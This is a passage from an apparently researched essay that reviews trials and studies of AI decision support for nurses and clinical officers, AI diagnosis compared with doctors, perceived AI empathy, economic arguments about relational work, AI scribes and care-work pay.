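Officers' care for particular conditions changed little. With the tool, they prescribed antibiotics to 76 percent of patients with a high fever, compared with 79 percent without it. Of adults newly diagnosed with high blood pressure, 17 percent started treatment in the AI group and 24 percent in the other, a difference that could be due to chance. Officers in both groups tested only about one in twenty of the patients they had identified as at risk of diabetes. But the AI group spent about 15 cents less per patient on antibiotics, which more than covered the cost of running the model.

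Officers also left much of the advice unused. Agweyu and colleagues had experts review 1,000 cases in which the tool gave a red alert. The experts rated 92 percent of the AI's outputs safe and appropriate and only 4 percent unsafe or inappropriate. Officers followed the advice fully in 20 percent of cases, partly in 57 percent and not at all in 23 percent. The experts considered the officer's response unjustified in 716 cases. They had faulted only 42 outputs, so at least 674 of those responses were to advice they considered neutral or better. Officers' usual mistake was therefore failing to act on sound advice. Time pressure may be one reason, since Njeri said the team may see five or six patients an hour.

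The trial may understate what the tool could do elsewhere. Penda already audited its officers' work and gave them feedback, which left less to improve than in a typical public clinic. Officers in the two groups also worked side by side and could learn from each other. Some in the comparison group may have used the tool before, because Penda had finished an earlier study of it four days before the trial began.

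### The earlier study at the same clinics

That study, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025), followed 39,849 visits at 15 Penda clinics. As part of a quality improvement effort, Penda had given the tool to about half of its clinical officers, chosen at random within each clinic. A panel of 108 doctors then read the records of 5,666 visits without knowing which officers had the tool. They found 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors among officers who had it. OpenAI funded the study, and some of its staff were co-authors. The Gates Foundation funded the later trial.

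Patients' own reports were less clear. When Penda phoned patients eight days later, 3.8 percent of those in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3 percent in the other group. The difference could be due to chance, and Penda lacked this information for about 60 percent of visits. As in the later trial, there was a definite improvement in the records but at most a slight one in patients' health.

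Errors also remained common with the tool. Korom and colleagues calculate that it prevented one diagnostic error for every 18 visits and one treatment error for every 14. Together with the percentages above, this implies that diagnostic errors fell from about 35 percent of visits to 29 percent, and treatment errors from about 57 percent to just under 50 percent. These rates are rough, because two doctors reading the same record often disagreed about whether it contained an error. Still, they suggest that officers with AI fell well short of what the panel considered good care. Neither Kenyan study included doctors treating similar patients under similar pressure, so neither can show whether an officer with AI does as well as a doctor.

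The software also did little until Penda's managers got involved. In the first month, officers with the tool left a red alert unresolved in 35 to 40 percent of visits, about as often as officers without it would have. Penda then appointed a respected colleague at each clinic to coach the rest, and showed officers how they ranked against their peers. The share of visits with an unresolved red alert fell to 20 percent. The reduction in treatment errors grew from 4 percent, which could have been chance, to 13 percent.

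Officers also seem to have learned from the tool. The share of visits that triggered a red alert at the first check fell from 45 to 35 percent in the AI group and hardly changed in the other group. If some officers from the AI group then joined the comparison group in the later trial, their better habits would have made the tool look less useful.

### Plans judged by doctors who saw the same patients

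Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, used a different method to avoid relying on written records alone. (An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of AI behind chatbots.) They studied 21 community health extension workers at two private clinics in Kano, Nigeria. These workers have a three-year diploma and usually work under a nurse or doctor, though in understaffed rural clinics they may be the main provider. In 77 percent of visits, the worker would normally have referred the patient to a doctor, so the study comes closer than the Kenyan ones to testing the upgrading claim.

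Each of the 660 patients first saw a health worker, who wrote a plan for tests and treatment. The worker then received the AI's advice and could revise the plan. Next, a doctor saw the same patient independently, provided the actual care, and then rated the worker's original and revised plans without being told which was which. The researchers also offered laboratory tests for malaria, urinary tract infection and anemia to patients with relevant symptoms.

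After receiving the AI's advice, the health workers changed their prescriptions for 54 percent of patients and their diagnoses for 41 percent. They reported that the AI had helped them provide better care in 95 percent of visits and had made an error in only 0.5 percent.

The doctors who had seen the patients were much less impressed. They found something wrong with 64 percent of the original plans and only about one percentage point fewer of the revised plans, a difference that could be due to chance. Revised plans were a little less likely to leave out a needed drug, but they included more useless tests, up from 8 per 100 patients to 10. AI may have reduced the most harmful errors, but these were too rare to be sure.

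The effects on laboratory testing were also mixed. With AI, workers ordered fewer malaria tests, which made sense because the study took place in the dry season and under 3 percent of patients had malaria. In one case, the AI advised a worker to confirm a positive malaria test before treating. The worker instead deleted the test from the plan and kept the drug, and the patient did have malaria. The AI also prompted 27 extra tests for anemia, which found one case.

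Doctors are an imperfect standard, however. The researchers' testing found 49 adults with anemia. The doctors ordered an anemia test for only four of them, while the health workers' original plans called for one for four and their revised plans for five. But the doctors ordered only 16 tests for patients without anemia, compared with 37 in the workers' original plans and 60 in the revised ones.

### Why people who read the notes saw more improvement

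Abaluck and colleagues also asked academic doctors to judge the plans for 59 patients from the written records alone. These reviewers found errors in 63 percent of the original plans and 48 percent of the revised ones. The doctors who had treated the same patients found errors in 93 percent and 90 percent. The researchers had picked these patients because the treating doctor considered the original plan especially harmful or saw a big difference between the two plans, so these error rates are not typical, but the two groups can still be compared because they rated the same plans.

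One explanation is that the AI and the academic reviewers had the same limited information. Suppose a patient is tired because of bleeding, but the health worker doesn't ask about bleeding, so it isn't in the record. The AI might add sensible advice about sleep and diet, and the revised plan would look better to reviewers who had only the record. A doctor who had asked about bleeding would see that both the original and revised plans missed the problem.

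The two groups of doctors may also have had different priorities. Much of their disagreement concerned patients with high blood pressure. The AI often led workers to act on it, and the academic reviewers gave more credit for this than the treating doctors did. The treating doctors may have thought it didn't help with the problem the patient came in for, or that the patient wouldn't keep up the treatment. The clinics' guidelines, which the researchers had included in the AI's instructions, gave high blood pressure low priority unless there were signs of severe heart trouble.

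The academic reviewers could still be right. High blood pressure does its damage over years, so a treating doctor focused on the day's complaint might undervalue the advice, and a 14-day measure like the one in Kenya would be too short to show the benefit. Better notes are therefore some evidence of better care, though weak.

### Telling good advice from bad

Decision support relies on the worker to catch the software's mistakes. To see whether the Nigerian workers did, Abaluck and colleagues had another AI model, GPT-5, sort the advice by whether it would move the worker's plan closer to the doctor's or further from it. The software suggested an average of 3.8 changes per patient. About 53 percent would have moved the plan closer, 35 percent would have moved it further away, and the rest would have done neither. Based on the researchers' counts, workers followed each kind of advice at the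 following rates.

| Subject of the advice | Followed when it brought the plan closer to the doctor's | Followed when it took the plan further away |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 37% | 34% |
| Drugs | 52% | 35% |
| Laboratory tests | 48% | 45% |
| What to tell the patient | 34% | 11% |

Overall, workers were hardly more likely to follow the AI's good advice than its bad advice. But they showed some ability to tell the two apart on drugs and a good deal on what to tell patients, though almost none on tests. The overall difference is so small partly because workers most often followed advice about drugs and tests, where more of the AI's suggestions were bad.

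A likely reason is that workers can best judge advice on matters they already know. Most health workers can tell whether a patient with diarrhea should drink more fluids. But to judge whether a tired patient needs an anemia test, a worker has to know how likely anemia is given everything else about the patient, which is the kind of knowledge the AI was meant to supply. Autor's fuse box example illustrates the same point.

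The researchers also checked whether poor notes caused the bad advice. They replaced the worker's account of the patient's symptoms and examination with the doctor's, and ran the AI again. Its suggestions about drugs and tests improved only slightly. The number that agreed with the doctor rose from 0.86 to 0.98 per patient, and the number that conflicted fell from 0.92 to 0.83. Better questions and examinations would therefore have helped somewhat, but most of the bad advice had another cause.

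Experts in Kenya approved of 92 percent of the AI's red alerts, while in Nigeria only about half of the AI's suggestions matched the doctor's judgment. The tools and clinics differed, and red alerts concern the most obvious problems, which may explain some of the gap. But the Kenyan experts judged the advice from written records, without seeing the patients, so they may have missed flaws similar to those the academic reviewers missed in Nigeria.

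### How AI does without the worker

If workers can't reliably improve on the AI's advice, a clinic might do better to let the AI decide. In several recent comparisons, AI diagnosed more accurately than doctors.

A study in *Science* tested OpenAI's o1 model on real patients from a Boston hospital's emergency department. Rock-Torcivia (2026), in *Study shows LLMs can diagnose ER patients more accurately than physicians*, reports that at check-in the model gave the right diagnosis or a very close one in 67 percent of cases. Two doctors with the same information did so in roughly 50 to 55 percent. The model's lead shrank to between 2 and 10 percent later in the visit, when more information was available. The study's preprint, *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (2024), also compared the model with hundreds of doctors on written cases and called its abilities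 superhuman.

In one of the written tasks, o1 earned a perfect score for its clinical reasoning in 98 percent of cases, compared with 35 percent for senior doctors. Such scores depend on how fully the answer explains the reasoning, which favors a model because it can easily write at length. The emergency cases are better evidence because they have a correct answer. But the model worked only from text, and in each case hospital staff had already questioned the patient and recorded what mattered.

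Newer systems do some of the questioning themselves. *堪比内科医生，科学家开发医疗AI模型管理患者* (Feng Weiwei, 2026) reports on two systems described in Nature in June 2026. MIRA, from Heidelberg University Hospital, interviewed simulated patients, ordered tests and chose treatments in more than 500 cases based on real emergency visits. It diagnosed 87.8 percent of cases correctly, compared with 78.1 percent for a panel of six doctors. Google's AMIE managed simulated patients over several visits. It reasoned about their care as well as 21 primary care doctors did, and chose tests and treatments more precisely. In October 2026, a Microsoft system was more than twice as accurate as generalist doctors on complex cases, according to *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses* (Revell, 2026). That comparison favors the AI, because generalists would normally send many such patients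 to a specialist.

Choosing a treatment may be harder for AI than diagnosing a disease. The Conversation's *AI is now very good at diagnosing health problems* (2026) argues that doctors are still better at weighing treatment options and tailoring care to the patient. AMIE's results suggest that this gap is closing too, at least when patients are simulated and treatment choices are judged against official guidelines.

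These results are good news for patients who can't see a doctor, but they complicate the upgrading claim. If the best arrangement is for a nurse to collect the facts and a program to make the diagnosis, the nurse's job fits the remainder claim better.

### Doctors who use AI

Doctors with AI also tend to do worse than the AI alone. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, which they expanded in 2026, built a test from questions that primary care doctors at Stanford had sent to specialists. Experts rated 4,249 actions that a doctor might take across 100 cases, according to how much each would help or harm the patient. The score combined two measures:

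F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of a plan's actions that were appropriate, and recall is the share of appropriate actions that the plan included. Errors that could cause severe harm counted more heavily.

The researchers had 101 generalist doctors each write plans for six cases. Each doctor wrote two plans without AI, two with access to GPT-5.4, the strongest model on this test at the time, and two with access to any resource they liked. Doctors did better when they could use AI, but they still scored below the leading models working alone. Those who used the provided chatbot averaged fewer than two rounds of messages per case and left many of its good suggestions out of their plans.

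The doctors still thought of useful steps that the AI missed, just as the AI thought of steps that they missed. If the doctors had added everything the AI suggested to their own plans, the combined plans would have scored higher than either alone. This is some of the best evidence that a professional can improve on a strong model, though it comes from doctors, not nurses. The scoring also penalized brief plans, because it often counted a step as missing when a plan only implied it. Many of the missing steps concerned follow-up and counseling, which a busy doctor might do without writing down.

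The models were not safe enough to follow blindly. They made errors that could cause severe harm in 2.9 to 24.6 percent of cases, depending on the model. More than 80 percent of these errors were omissions, which a nurse would not catch by checking each suggestion for mistakes. But doing nothing would have risked severe harm in 37 percent of cases, more than with any of the models. A patient who has no access to a specialist may well be better off with imperfect advice than with none.

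An earlier experiment with radiologists helps explain why experts gain so little. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the economist Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues gave radiologists chest X-rays with or without an AI's predictions. The AI was more accurate than most of the radiologists, but seeing its predictions did not make them more accurate on average. They gave the predictions too little weight relative to their own judgment, and they treated the two as independent evidence although both came largely from the same image. If both are based on the same shadow in an X-ray, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two separate tests. The researchers concluded that it would usually be better to give a case to either the radiologist or the AI than to both together.

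The Nigerian workers and the American doctors both passed over good advice, but probably for different reasons. The doctors had their own opinions to weigh against the AI's, while the health workers often lacked the knowledge to tell which suggestions were good. More training may help people catch bad advice but also make them slower to accept good advice.

### What a trained person adds

A study of people with no medical training suggests that the results of using AI to diagnose depend heavily on the person using it. Andrew Bean and colleagues at the University of Oxford gave 1,298 people in the UK written medical scenarios and asked what might be wrong and what to do about it. Some could consult a chatbot, while others used whatever they would normally use at home. When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the AI models, they named a relevant condition in 94.9 percent of cases.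 People who consulted the same models named one in fewer than 34.5 percent of cases, no better than the people without them. Users often left out important details, and they had trouble picking the right condition when the chatbot offered several.

GPT-4o, one of the three models in that experiment, also powered AI Consult, the tool used in Kenya. It improved trained officers' written diagnoses in Kenya but had no measurable benefit for lay people in the UK. Training is probably part of the reason. The tool's design may also have contributed, since AI Consult read the notes automatically and officers didn't have to think of questions to ask it. No study described here gave the same tool to trained and untrained people treating the same patients, which would be the most direct way to measure what training adds.

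The health worker's clearest contribution is the physical examination. GPT-4o could detect from the notes that the baby's heart rate was high, but Njeri had to listen to his chest and recognize that the sound was abnormal. The AI made the visit better because somebody in the room could act on its suggestion. Interpreting a heart murmur, unlike taking a temperature, may also be hard enough to help protect a nurse's pay.

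Nurses' ability to ask the right questions may be a less lasting advantage. The UK participants didn't know which details to report, and a nurse would know. But MIRA could interview patients itself, at least when the patients were simulated. The simulated patients' answers came from records that hospital staff had compiled. A real patient may be frightened or embarrassed, or may not realize that a symptom matters. Bean and colleagues found that tests with simulated patients failed to predict the trouble real people had with chatbots, so MIRA's success doesn't show that nurses aren't needed to take a history.

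The evidence is weakest for the idea that workers will catch the AI's errors. The Nigerian workers followed bad advice almost as often as good advice. The Kenyan officers rarely met bad advice, so their results provide little evidence of how well they would have spotted it. Some workers may also get worse at spotting bad advice as they come to rely on the software. Patients might still want a person to explain the diagnosis and take responsibility for it, which is a separate reason to employ health workers.

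### Newer models and a more direct test

The models in the trials with health workers are old by the standards of late 2026. The Kenyan officers used GPT-4o in early and mid 2025. Penda had chosen it partly for its speed, because officers stopped waiting when advice came too slowly. The Nigerian study ran from January to May 2025. o1, which beat the emergency doctors, dates from late 2024. GPT-5.4, used in the study of American doctors, is much more recent, but companies have since released stronger models.

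Better models would probably help most in Nigeria, where much of the advice was poor, because workers who can't tell good suggestions from bad would get fewer bad ones. In Kenya, the advice already seemed mostly sound and officers didn't act on much of it, so a more accurate model alone might change little. Jonathan Chen, a Stanford professor who was not involved in the Kenyan trial, suggested to Michigan Public that future tools could draft the notes for the worker to edit, or talk to patients directly. Either change might get more of the AI's advice into patients' care, but it would also leave fewer decisions to the worker.

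Unlike the African trials, a trial in India compares nurses using AI with doctors. According to DecenTrialz's *Assessing the Effectiveness of Large Language Model (LLM)-Enabled Nurse Treatment Planning*, the researchers planned to enroll 672 patients in rural and semi-urban areas with high blood pressure, diabetes, fever, breathlessness, or muscle or joint pain. Each patient sees both a doctor and a nurse using an AI tool during the same visit, in random order. Assessors who don't know which consultation is which then score the quality of care from audio recordings. The trial is designed to test whether the nurses are "non-inferior," meaning that any shortfall in their scores compared with the doctors' is within a margin set in advance.

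The trial began in January 2026 and was due to end on July 31, according to DecenTrialz, but results don't seem to be available yet. A good result for the nurses would be the most direct support so far for the upgrading claim. It would not show whether their patients recover equally well, because the main measure is the quality of the consultation. The trial also has no group of nurses working without AI, so it can't show how much of the nurses' performance comes from the tool.

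## Whether relational work stays human and what it pays

A nurse whose software makes the diagnosis still has to examine the patient, explain what is wrong and persuade him to take the pills. The remainder claim depends on people keeping this work and earning good pay for it. The sociologist Allison Pugh calls much of this work connective labor. In UVA Today's *Is Automation Making Your Life Worse?*, an interview about her 2024 book *The Last Human Job*, she defines it as "the work of seeing the other" and having that person feel seen, as part of creating value. For example, a patient who expects a scolding may not admit that he skips his insulin. A nurse who puts him at ease can find this out and treat the real problem.

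In *The Irreducible Link*, a review of Pugh's book, Thomé (2025) reports that Pugh did about 100 interviews, mainly with therapists, doctors and teachers, and spent 300 hours observing clinics, schools, therapy sessions and a robotics laboratory. Pugh concludes that AI can't replace connective labor without harming the people who benefit from it, because the work involves using one's body, reading emotions, improvising and recovering from mistakes, where an apology can even strengthen the relationship. But interviews with people who do the work mostly show what they believe they contribute. It takes experiments to find out whether patients would miss it, and the answer differs between the parts of relational work: attention, trust, persuasion, touch and taking responsibility for the outcome.

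### Attention, and what a label does to it

In writing, AI already comes across as more attentive than most clinicians. *AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals* (Howcroft, Bennett-Weston and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 15 studies that compared chatbots' and health professionals' answers to real patients. In nearly all of them, the raters didn't know who had written each answer. Raters found the chatbot more empathic in 13 studies and the humans more empathic in two, both in dermatology. The chatbots' pooled advantage was 0.87 standard deviations, or about two points on a ten-point scale. Most of the studies involved doctors, but a supervised chatbot also scored higher than reception nurses in one randomized trial.

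The design of these comparisons favors AI in some ways. Raters judged only text, which leaves out tone of voice and touch, and they were usually not the patients who had asked the questions. Four of the studies used material from Reddit, where health professionals answer strangers for free and have little reason to write at length.

Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall (2025), in *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?*, separated the effect of a reply's words from the effect of being told who wrote them. They showed 1,454 Americans a patient's question from Reddit and one reply, and asked them to imagine being the patient. Either a physician or ChatGPT had written the reply, and the researchers varied which of the two they named as the author. Participants gave these average empathy ratings, on a scale from 1 to 5.

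| | Told that a physician wrote it | Told that a chatbot wrote it |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot's reply | 3.65 | 3.30 |
| Physician's reply | 2.58 | 2.33 |

The chatbot's wording raised ratings by about a point, and the physician label raised them by only about 0.3. Participants therefore rated an openly labeled chatbot well above an openly labeled physician. A separate group of coders, who didn't know who had written each reply, found the physicians' replies much more rushed and less reassuring than the chatbot's. A nurse with enough time, which a chatbot always has, might close much of that gap.

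The label also matters in other research. In the experiments behind *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (2025), AI wrote the messages, but the researchers told some participants that a human had. Those participants felt less supported if they suspected that AI had helped. A nurse who lets software draft warm messages to patients could therefore lose some of the credit for the messages she writes herself. But the penalty doesn't always appear. In an experiment in *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (2026), people preferred relationship advice written by AI, whatever its label. However, 31 percent failed a check on whether they remembered the task, so many may have paid little attention to the label.

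### Which one people choose

In three experiments reported in *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht, 2026), participants imagined themselves in situations such as finding that their father had died, and chose each time whether a human or an AI should write the response. They chose the human 57 to 62 percent of the time, yet rated the AI's responses higher. In the second experiment, where research assistants wrote the human responses, the AI led by about 0.8 points on a seven-point scale. Its lead shrank to about 0.2 points in the third, where the human responses came from trained crisis responders and other people whose writing had impressed earlier judges. The smaller gap suggests that relational skill varies a good deal and that the best of it is scarce.

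Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, found a weaker preference for humans. Between 63 and 76 percent of their participants preferred to discuss an emotional experience with AI rather than with a stranger, and those who did expected much less judgment from it. In two experiments, the researchers then assigned partners at random. AI received clearly better ratings than humans only from participants who had preferred AI. A clinic that replaces nurses with chatbots would therefore probably disappoint the patients who wanted a nurse.

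But those patients' preferences may not last. After a five-minute chat with AI, 70 percent of participants said they would choose AI next time, compared with 46 percent of those who had chatted with a person. Shi and colleagues also worked with OpenAI on a study in which 981 people talked to ChatGPT every day for 28 days. Participants could say they would discuss personal issues with AI, a human, or both. The share choosing AI rose from 25.4 to 31.9 percent, and the share choosing a human fell from 82.1 to 76.5 percent. The share choosing a human fell by ten percentage points among participants told to discuss personal topics with ChatGPT, but hardly changed among those who discussed impersonal topics.

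The human in the laboratory experiments was a stranger typing messages, and patients may feel differently about a nurse they have known for years. Still, some of today's demand for human attention seems to come from people who haven't yet tried getting it from AI, and that demand will probably shrink.

People would also pay little for emotional support from AI. In the survey in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), the median participant would pay $2 a month for AI help with mental health and emotional support, compared with $5 for medicine and physical health and $8.99 for work. People may want emotional support from a human, or they may expect it to be free whoever provides it, which would be bad for nurses' pay too.

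### Trust, persuasion, touch and responsibility

Trust followed the same pattern as empathy in the experiment by Ruben and colleagues. Believing that a physician had written a reply raised trust in it by about 0.4 points, but participants still trusted an openly labeled chatbot (3.58) more than an openly labeled physician (3.12). The participants had nothing at stake, though, so a patient deciding whether to have an operation might care more about who is giving the advice.

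Friendliness from a machine can also put people off. *Socially Fluent, Socially Awkward* (2026) describes four experiments with an AI customer service representative that either got straight to business or first made small talk, for instance about the flu season. The researchers say the small talk backfired because customers don't expect it from AI and find it awkward. A nurse who chats about the weather while taking blood is less likely to put a patient off.

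AI can be persuasive. In a 2024 experiment by the psychologist Thomas Costello and colleagues, a conversation with an AI model reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory by about 20 percent, and the effect lasted at least two months. But getting someone to take a pill every day for years is harder than changing their mind once, and may depend on their not wanting to let another person down. Pugh told UVA Today that even the engineers who try to automate this work accept that people motivate one another, and sometimes build human contact into their apps for that reason.

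AI is furthest from supplying touch, because touch takes a body. Chatbots can't bathe a frail patient or hold a basin, and robots that could do so safely in an ordinary home are not in general use. However, most adults can learn these tasks fairly quickly, so the need for a body protects the number of care jobs more than their pay.

Whether a human must answer for an outcome depends on law as much as on anyone's preferences. *Human-Provenance Verification should be Treated as Labor Infrastructure in AI-Saturated Markets* (2026) distinguishes work that people value for a human's presence, such as therapy, from work in which a licensed human has to take responsibility even if AI does the task. The second kind lasts only as long as the rules that require it. It may also employ few people, because one professional can sign off on a lot of AI's work. The professional who signs will often be a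 doctor rather than a nurse.

### Whether a better relationship improves health

Insurers have more reason to pay for good relationships between patients and clinicians if those relationships make patients healthier. In 2014, John Kelley and colleagues combined the results of 13 randomized trials of ways to improve these relationships, such as training clinicians to communicate better. Health outcomes improved by an average of 0.11 standard deviations, a small benefit that would move a patient from the 50th percentile to about the 54th.

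These trials compared better human relationships with ordinary ones, so they don't measure what patients would lose with no person at all, which could be much more. Most studies of continuity of care also find lower death rates among patients who keep seeing the same doctor, but those studies are observational, and people with settled lives may be more likely both to keep their doctor and to live longer.

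### Imas's case for a relational sector

Even if AI could supply most of this, people might pay for a human because they want one. Alex Imas, an economist at the University of Chicago, makes this argument in *What will be scarce?* He predicts the growth of a "relational sector" of goods and services that people value partly because a human provided them. He includes nurses, teachers, therapists and childcare workers as well as artists and tailors.

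The argument starts from farming, which employed about 40 percent of American workers in 1900 and employs less than 2 percent now. Machines made food cheap and people can only eat so much, so they spent the savings on other things, and jobs shifted to the industries that supplied them. Imas cites a 2021 study by Diego Comin and colleagues, which attributes over 75 percent of such shifts between sectors to rising incomes and about a quarter to changes in relative prices. Dartmouth's *New Study Finds That Income, Not Prices, Drives the Economy* (2021) gives health and education as examples of what people buy more of as they get richer. If AI makes most goods cheap, people will in effect be richer, and Imas expects them to spend more of their money on other people's time.

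To support this, he points out that in 2022 the top fifth of American households by income spent 4.3 times as much overall as the bottom fifth, and that the gap was much wider for eating out, entertainment and education. He also describes an experiment he ran with Graelin Mandel, in which people bid for art prints. People valued human-made work 44 percent more when it was the only copy rather than one of many, but AI-generated work only 21 percent more. They seemed to feel that AI-generated work could always be reproduced.

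The experiment is weak evidence about nursing. A collector may want a print more because nobody else can have it, but a patient with a fever doesn't want a nurse more because other patients lack one. The spending figures have a similar weakness. Rich families pay for good schools and doctors partly because they expect better results, and until recently only people could deliver them. Imas notes that education, care, hospitality and similar services employ nearly 50 million Americans. That number measures current employment, not how many customers would still insist on a person if a machine did the job as well.

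The economist Philip Trammell takes up the longer-term question in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026) He first shows how a mild taste for human services could make them dominate spending. Suppose a person's satisfaction is

*u* = 10(1 − e^(−*K*)) + (1 − e^(−*L*))

where *K* is the quantity of machine-made goods per person and *L* the quantity of human services. Machines can provide up to 10 units of satisfaction and people only 1. But *K* can keep growing, while the supply of human time can't. If prices reflect what one more unit is worth to buyers and *L* stays at 1, human services take about 9 percent of spending when *K* is 1, 52 percent when it is 5 and 99 percent when it is 10. By then, people have so many machine-made goods that another one is worth almost nothing to them.

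Trammell nonetheless thinks that labor's share of income will probably fall toward zero. One reason is that enjoying a human service takes time. If *L* instead stands for the fraction of a person's time spent on human services, satisfaction might be

*u* = (1 − *L*) × *N*(1 − e^(−*K*)) + *L*

where *N* is the quality of what machines offer. Once *N*(1 − e^(−*K*)) exceeds 1, an hour with a machine is worth more than an hour with a person, and people stop buying human services altogether. Many passengers already prefer a driverless taxi to one with a driver, and Trammell argues that they wouldn't switch back even if the driver were free.

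In a comment on Imas's essay, Trammell adds that since the Dark Ages, the rich have probably spent a larger share of their income than the poor on human performers. People are now hundreds of times richer, yet they spend almost nothing on performers because inventors kept producing new things to buy. So what today's rich buy doesn't reliably predict what everyone will buy once they are as rich.

Imas accepts that labor's share of income may fall and claims only that the relational sector will remain a substantial part of the economy, so the two economists disagree less than they seem to. Trammell's argument about time applies better to concerts than to nursing, because a patient recovering from surgery has to spend the time anyway and may well want company. But neither argument shows that nurses would be well paid. Imas's opening example is Starbucks, which tried automating more of its work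 and then went back to hiring more baristas per store. Customers wanted to be served by people, but that demand has not made barista work a middle-class job.

### The case for a larger care economy

Governments can also create demand for care, and some economists argue that they should. The University of Oxford's *Who gets to define care in the age of AI* (2026) reports that in June 2026 OpenAI recommended helping displaced workers move into human-centered work, especially care. The commentary raises the question of whether such language reflects genuine concern, since AI companies have an interest in where displaced workers are supposed to go.

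The proposal builds on existing job growth. Health care and social assistance employed 23.9 million people in the US private sector in June 2026, and official projections add nearly two million jobs between 2024 and 2034, mainly because the population is aging. Supporters argue that AI could speed up this growth by raising incomes and making each service cheaper to provide. At one children's hospital, faster image processing has cut some heart scans from about 90 minutes to 10. The hospital can then scan more children, so more parents need someone to explain the findings. Supporters also point out that people want better care as well as more of it. Patients may want longer appointments and a phone call after they go home, even though they don't want twice as many hospital stays.

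They concede that the market alone won't bring this about. The people who need the most care, such as children and the very old, often have the least money. Care also benefits people who don't pay for it, such as a daughter who can go back to work because her parent was treated well. A large expansion would therefore need public money. A hospital could also just as easily use the same faster scanner to cut staff. A financial analyst who loses their job would need time to retrain as a nurse, and those who do retrain will add to the supply of care workers, which by itself would lower their pay.

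### Where the minutes saved on paperwork go

A more immediate hope is that AI will take over paperwork and leave clinicians more time for patients. The best test is the AI scribe, software that listens to a visit and drafts the notes. *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025) reports a trial that randomly assigned 238 outpatient physicians to one of two scribes or to neither. One scribe cut the time physicians spent on notes by about a tenth, while the other made no clear difference. According to *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*, a systematic review, both lowered physicians' ratings of their workload, by 40 and 32 points on a scale that runs to 400.

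In a second trial, clinicians started using a scribe at different times in random order. Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial* reports that their documentation time fell by about 22 minutes a day. They also felt less exhausted and less detached from other people, though their sense of professional fulfillment didn't clearly improve. Taking all the evidence together, the systematic review rates confidence that scribes save time as low, because the results vary so much between studies.

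Neither trial tracked much of what clinicians did with the time they saved. Some evidence comes from a larger, non-randomized study that compared about 1,800 clinicians who adopted AI scribes at five US health systems with 6,770 who didn't. HIT Consultant reports that for every eight hours of scheduled appointments, adopters spent 16 fewer minutes writing notes but only 13.4 fewer minutes in the patient record overall. The Medical Republic's *Not much time saved by AI scribes, large study finds* quotes the researchers' suggestion that clinicians used some of the time to check the notes, answer messages and deal with test results.

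Adopters also saw about half a patient more per week. Mass General Brigham's *AI scribes linked to modest reductions in EHR documentation time* reports extra revenue of $167 a month per clinician and no significant change in work outside normal hours. For a clinician with 32 hours of appointments a week, the scribe would save about 54 minutes, and half of a 20-minute visit would use 10 of them. Most of the time saved therefore didn't go to extra appointments, and it isn't clear that it went to free evenings. Some may have gone to longer conversations, but the time a clinician spends logged in to the record doesn't measure that.

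*Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout* surveyed 263 physicians and advanced practice practitioners, a group that includes NPs, before and after 30 days with a scribe. The clinicians said they could focus better on patients, and the share with burnout fell from 51.9 to 38.8 percent. The study had no comparison group, so some of this may reflect enthusiasm for a new tool. The evidence is therefore stronger that scribes relieve clinicians than that they give patients more time. The time saved is also small enough that a manager could use it up by adding one appointment a day.

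### What nurses say

These studies tested scribes on doctors and advanced practice practitioners, so they provide little evidence about ordinary nurses. Lichtenberg (2026) writes in *The most valuable worker in the AI economy is Nurse Dana* that such tools already cut hours of paperwork from nursing shifts, but he cites no trial. Unlike doctors, nurses record small observations throughout a shift, often without any conversation that software could transcribe.

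Paperwork can also move from doctors to nurses. In AlgoSoc's *Labour politics and why AI hasn't 'fixed' healthcare* (2025), Martijn Logtenberg cites studies in which hospitals introduced electronic records to help doctors, who then often passed the record-keeping on to nurses. He also describes research on an algorithm that warned of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Nurses had to chase, and sometimes argue with, doctors about the patients it flagged. Getting a senior colleague to act on a warning takes tact and persistence, so the algorithm created relational work as well as saving effort. There is no sign that the nurses were paid more for this work.

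In a 2024 survey by National Nurses United, the largest union of registered nurses in the US, most respondents did not trust their employers to put patient safety first when introducing AI. Many also complained that software for estimating how much care each patient needs overlooked emotional needs and the time it takes to teach patients and families. The union campaigns on the issue, so its members may be warier than other nurses. Still, hospitals could lose relational work without deciding to, because they won't schedule a nurse to spend an hour calming a frightened family if the software that sets staffing levels doesn't count that time.

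### Why care pays badly and nursing doesn't

Home health and personal care aides do some of the most relational work, often alone with the same client for months. In May 2025 the median aide in the US earned $17.21 an hour, or about $35,800 for a full year. The median registered nurse earns $93,600, according to Lichtenberg, and the median American worker $49,500. Aides earn much less than the median worker, so relational work does not command good pay by itself.

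Aides' low pay is only partly due to how little formal training they need. In a 2002 study, the sociologists Paula England and Michelle Budig and the economist Nancy Folbre followed young American workers as they moved in and out of jobs in teaching, counseling, health services and childcare. Care jobs paid roughly 5 to 10 percent less than other jobs, even after the researchers accounted for education, experience and job demands. Because they compared the same people in different jobs, the gap can't simply reflect less capable people choosing care. Both men and women lost pay, though more women did because more of them worked in care.

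Researchers offer several explanations for this care wage penalty. Employers may undervalue care because women have traditionally done it unpaid at home. The people who benefit from care often can't pay for it or aren't billed for it. Some workers accept lower pay because they find the work meaningful, and those attached to their patients are reluctant to strike. Another explanation is that, as Pugh told UVA Today, people pay for a student to learn algebra or a patient to manage diabetes, but not for the connection that makes it possible. AI wouldn't directly change any of this, but it might make the penalty worse if people who lose office jobs look for meaningful work.

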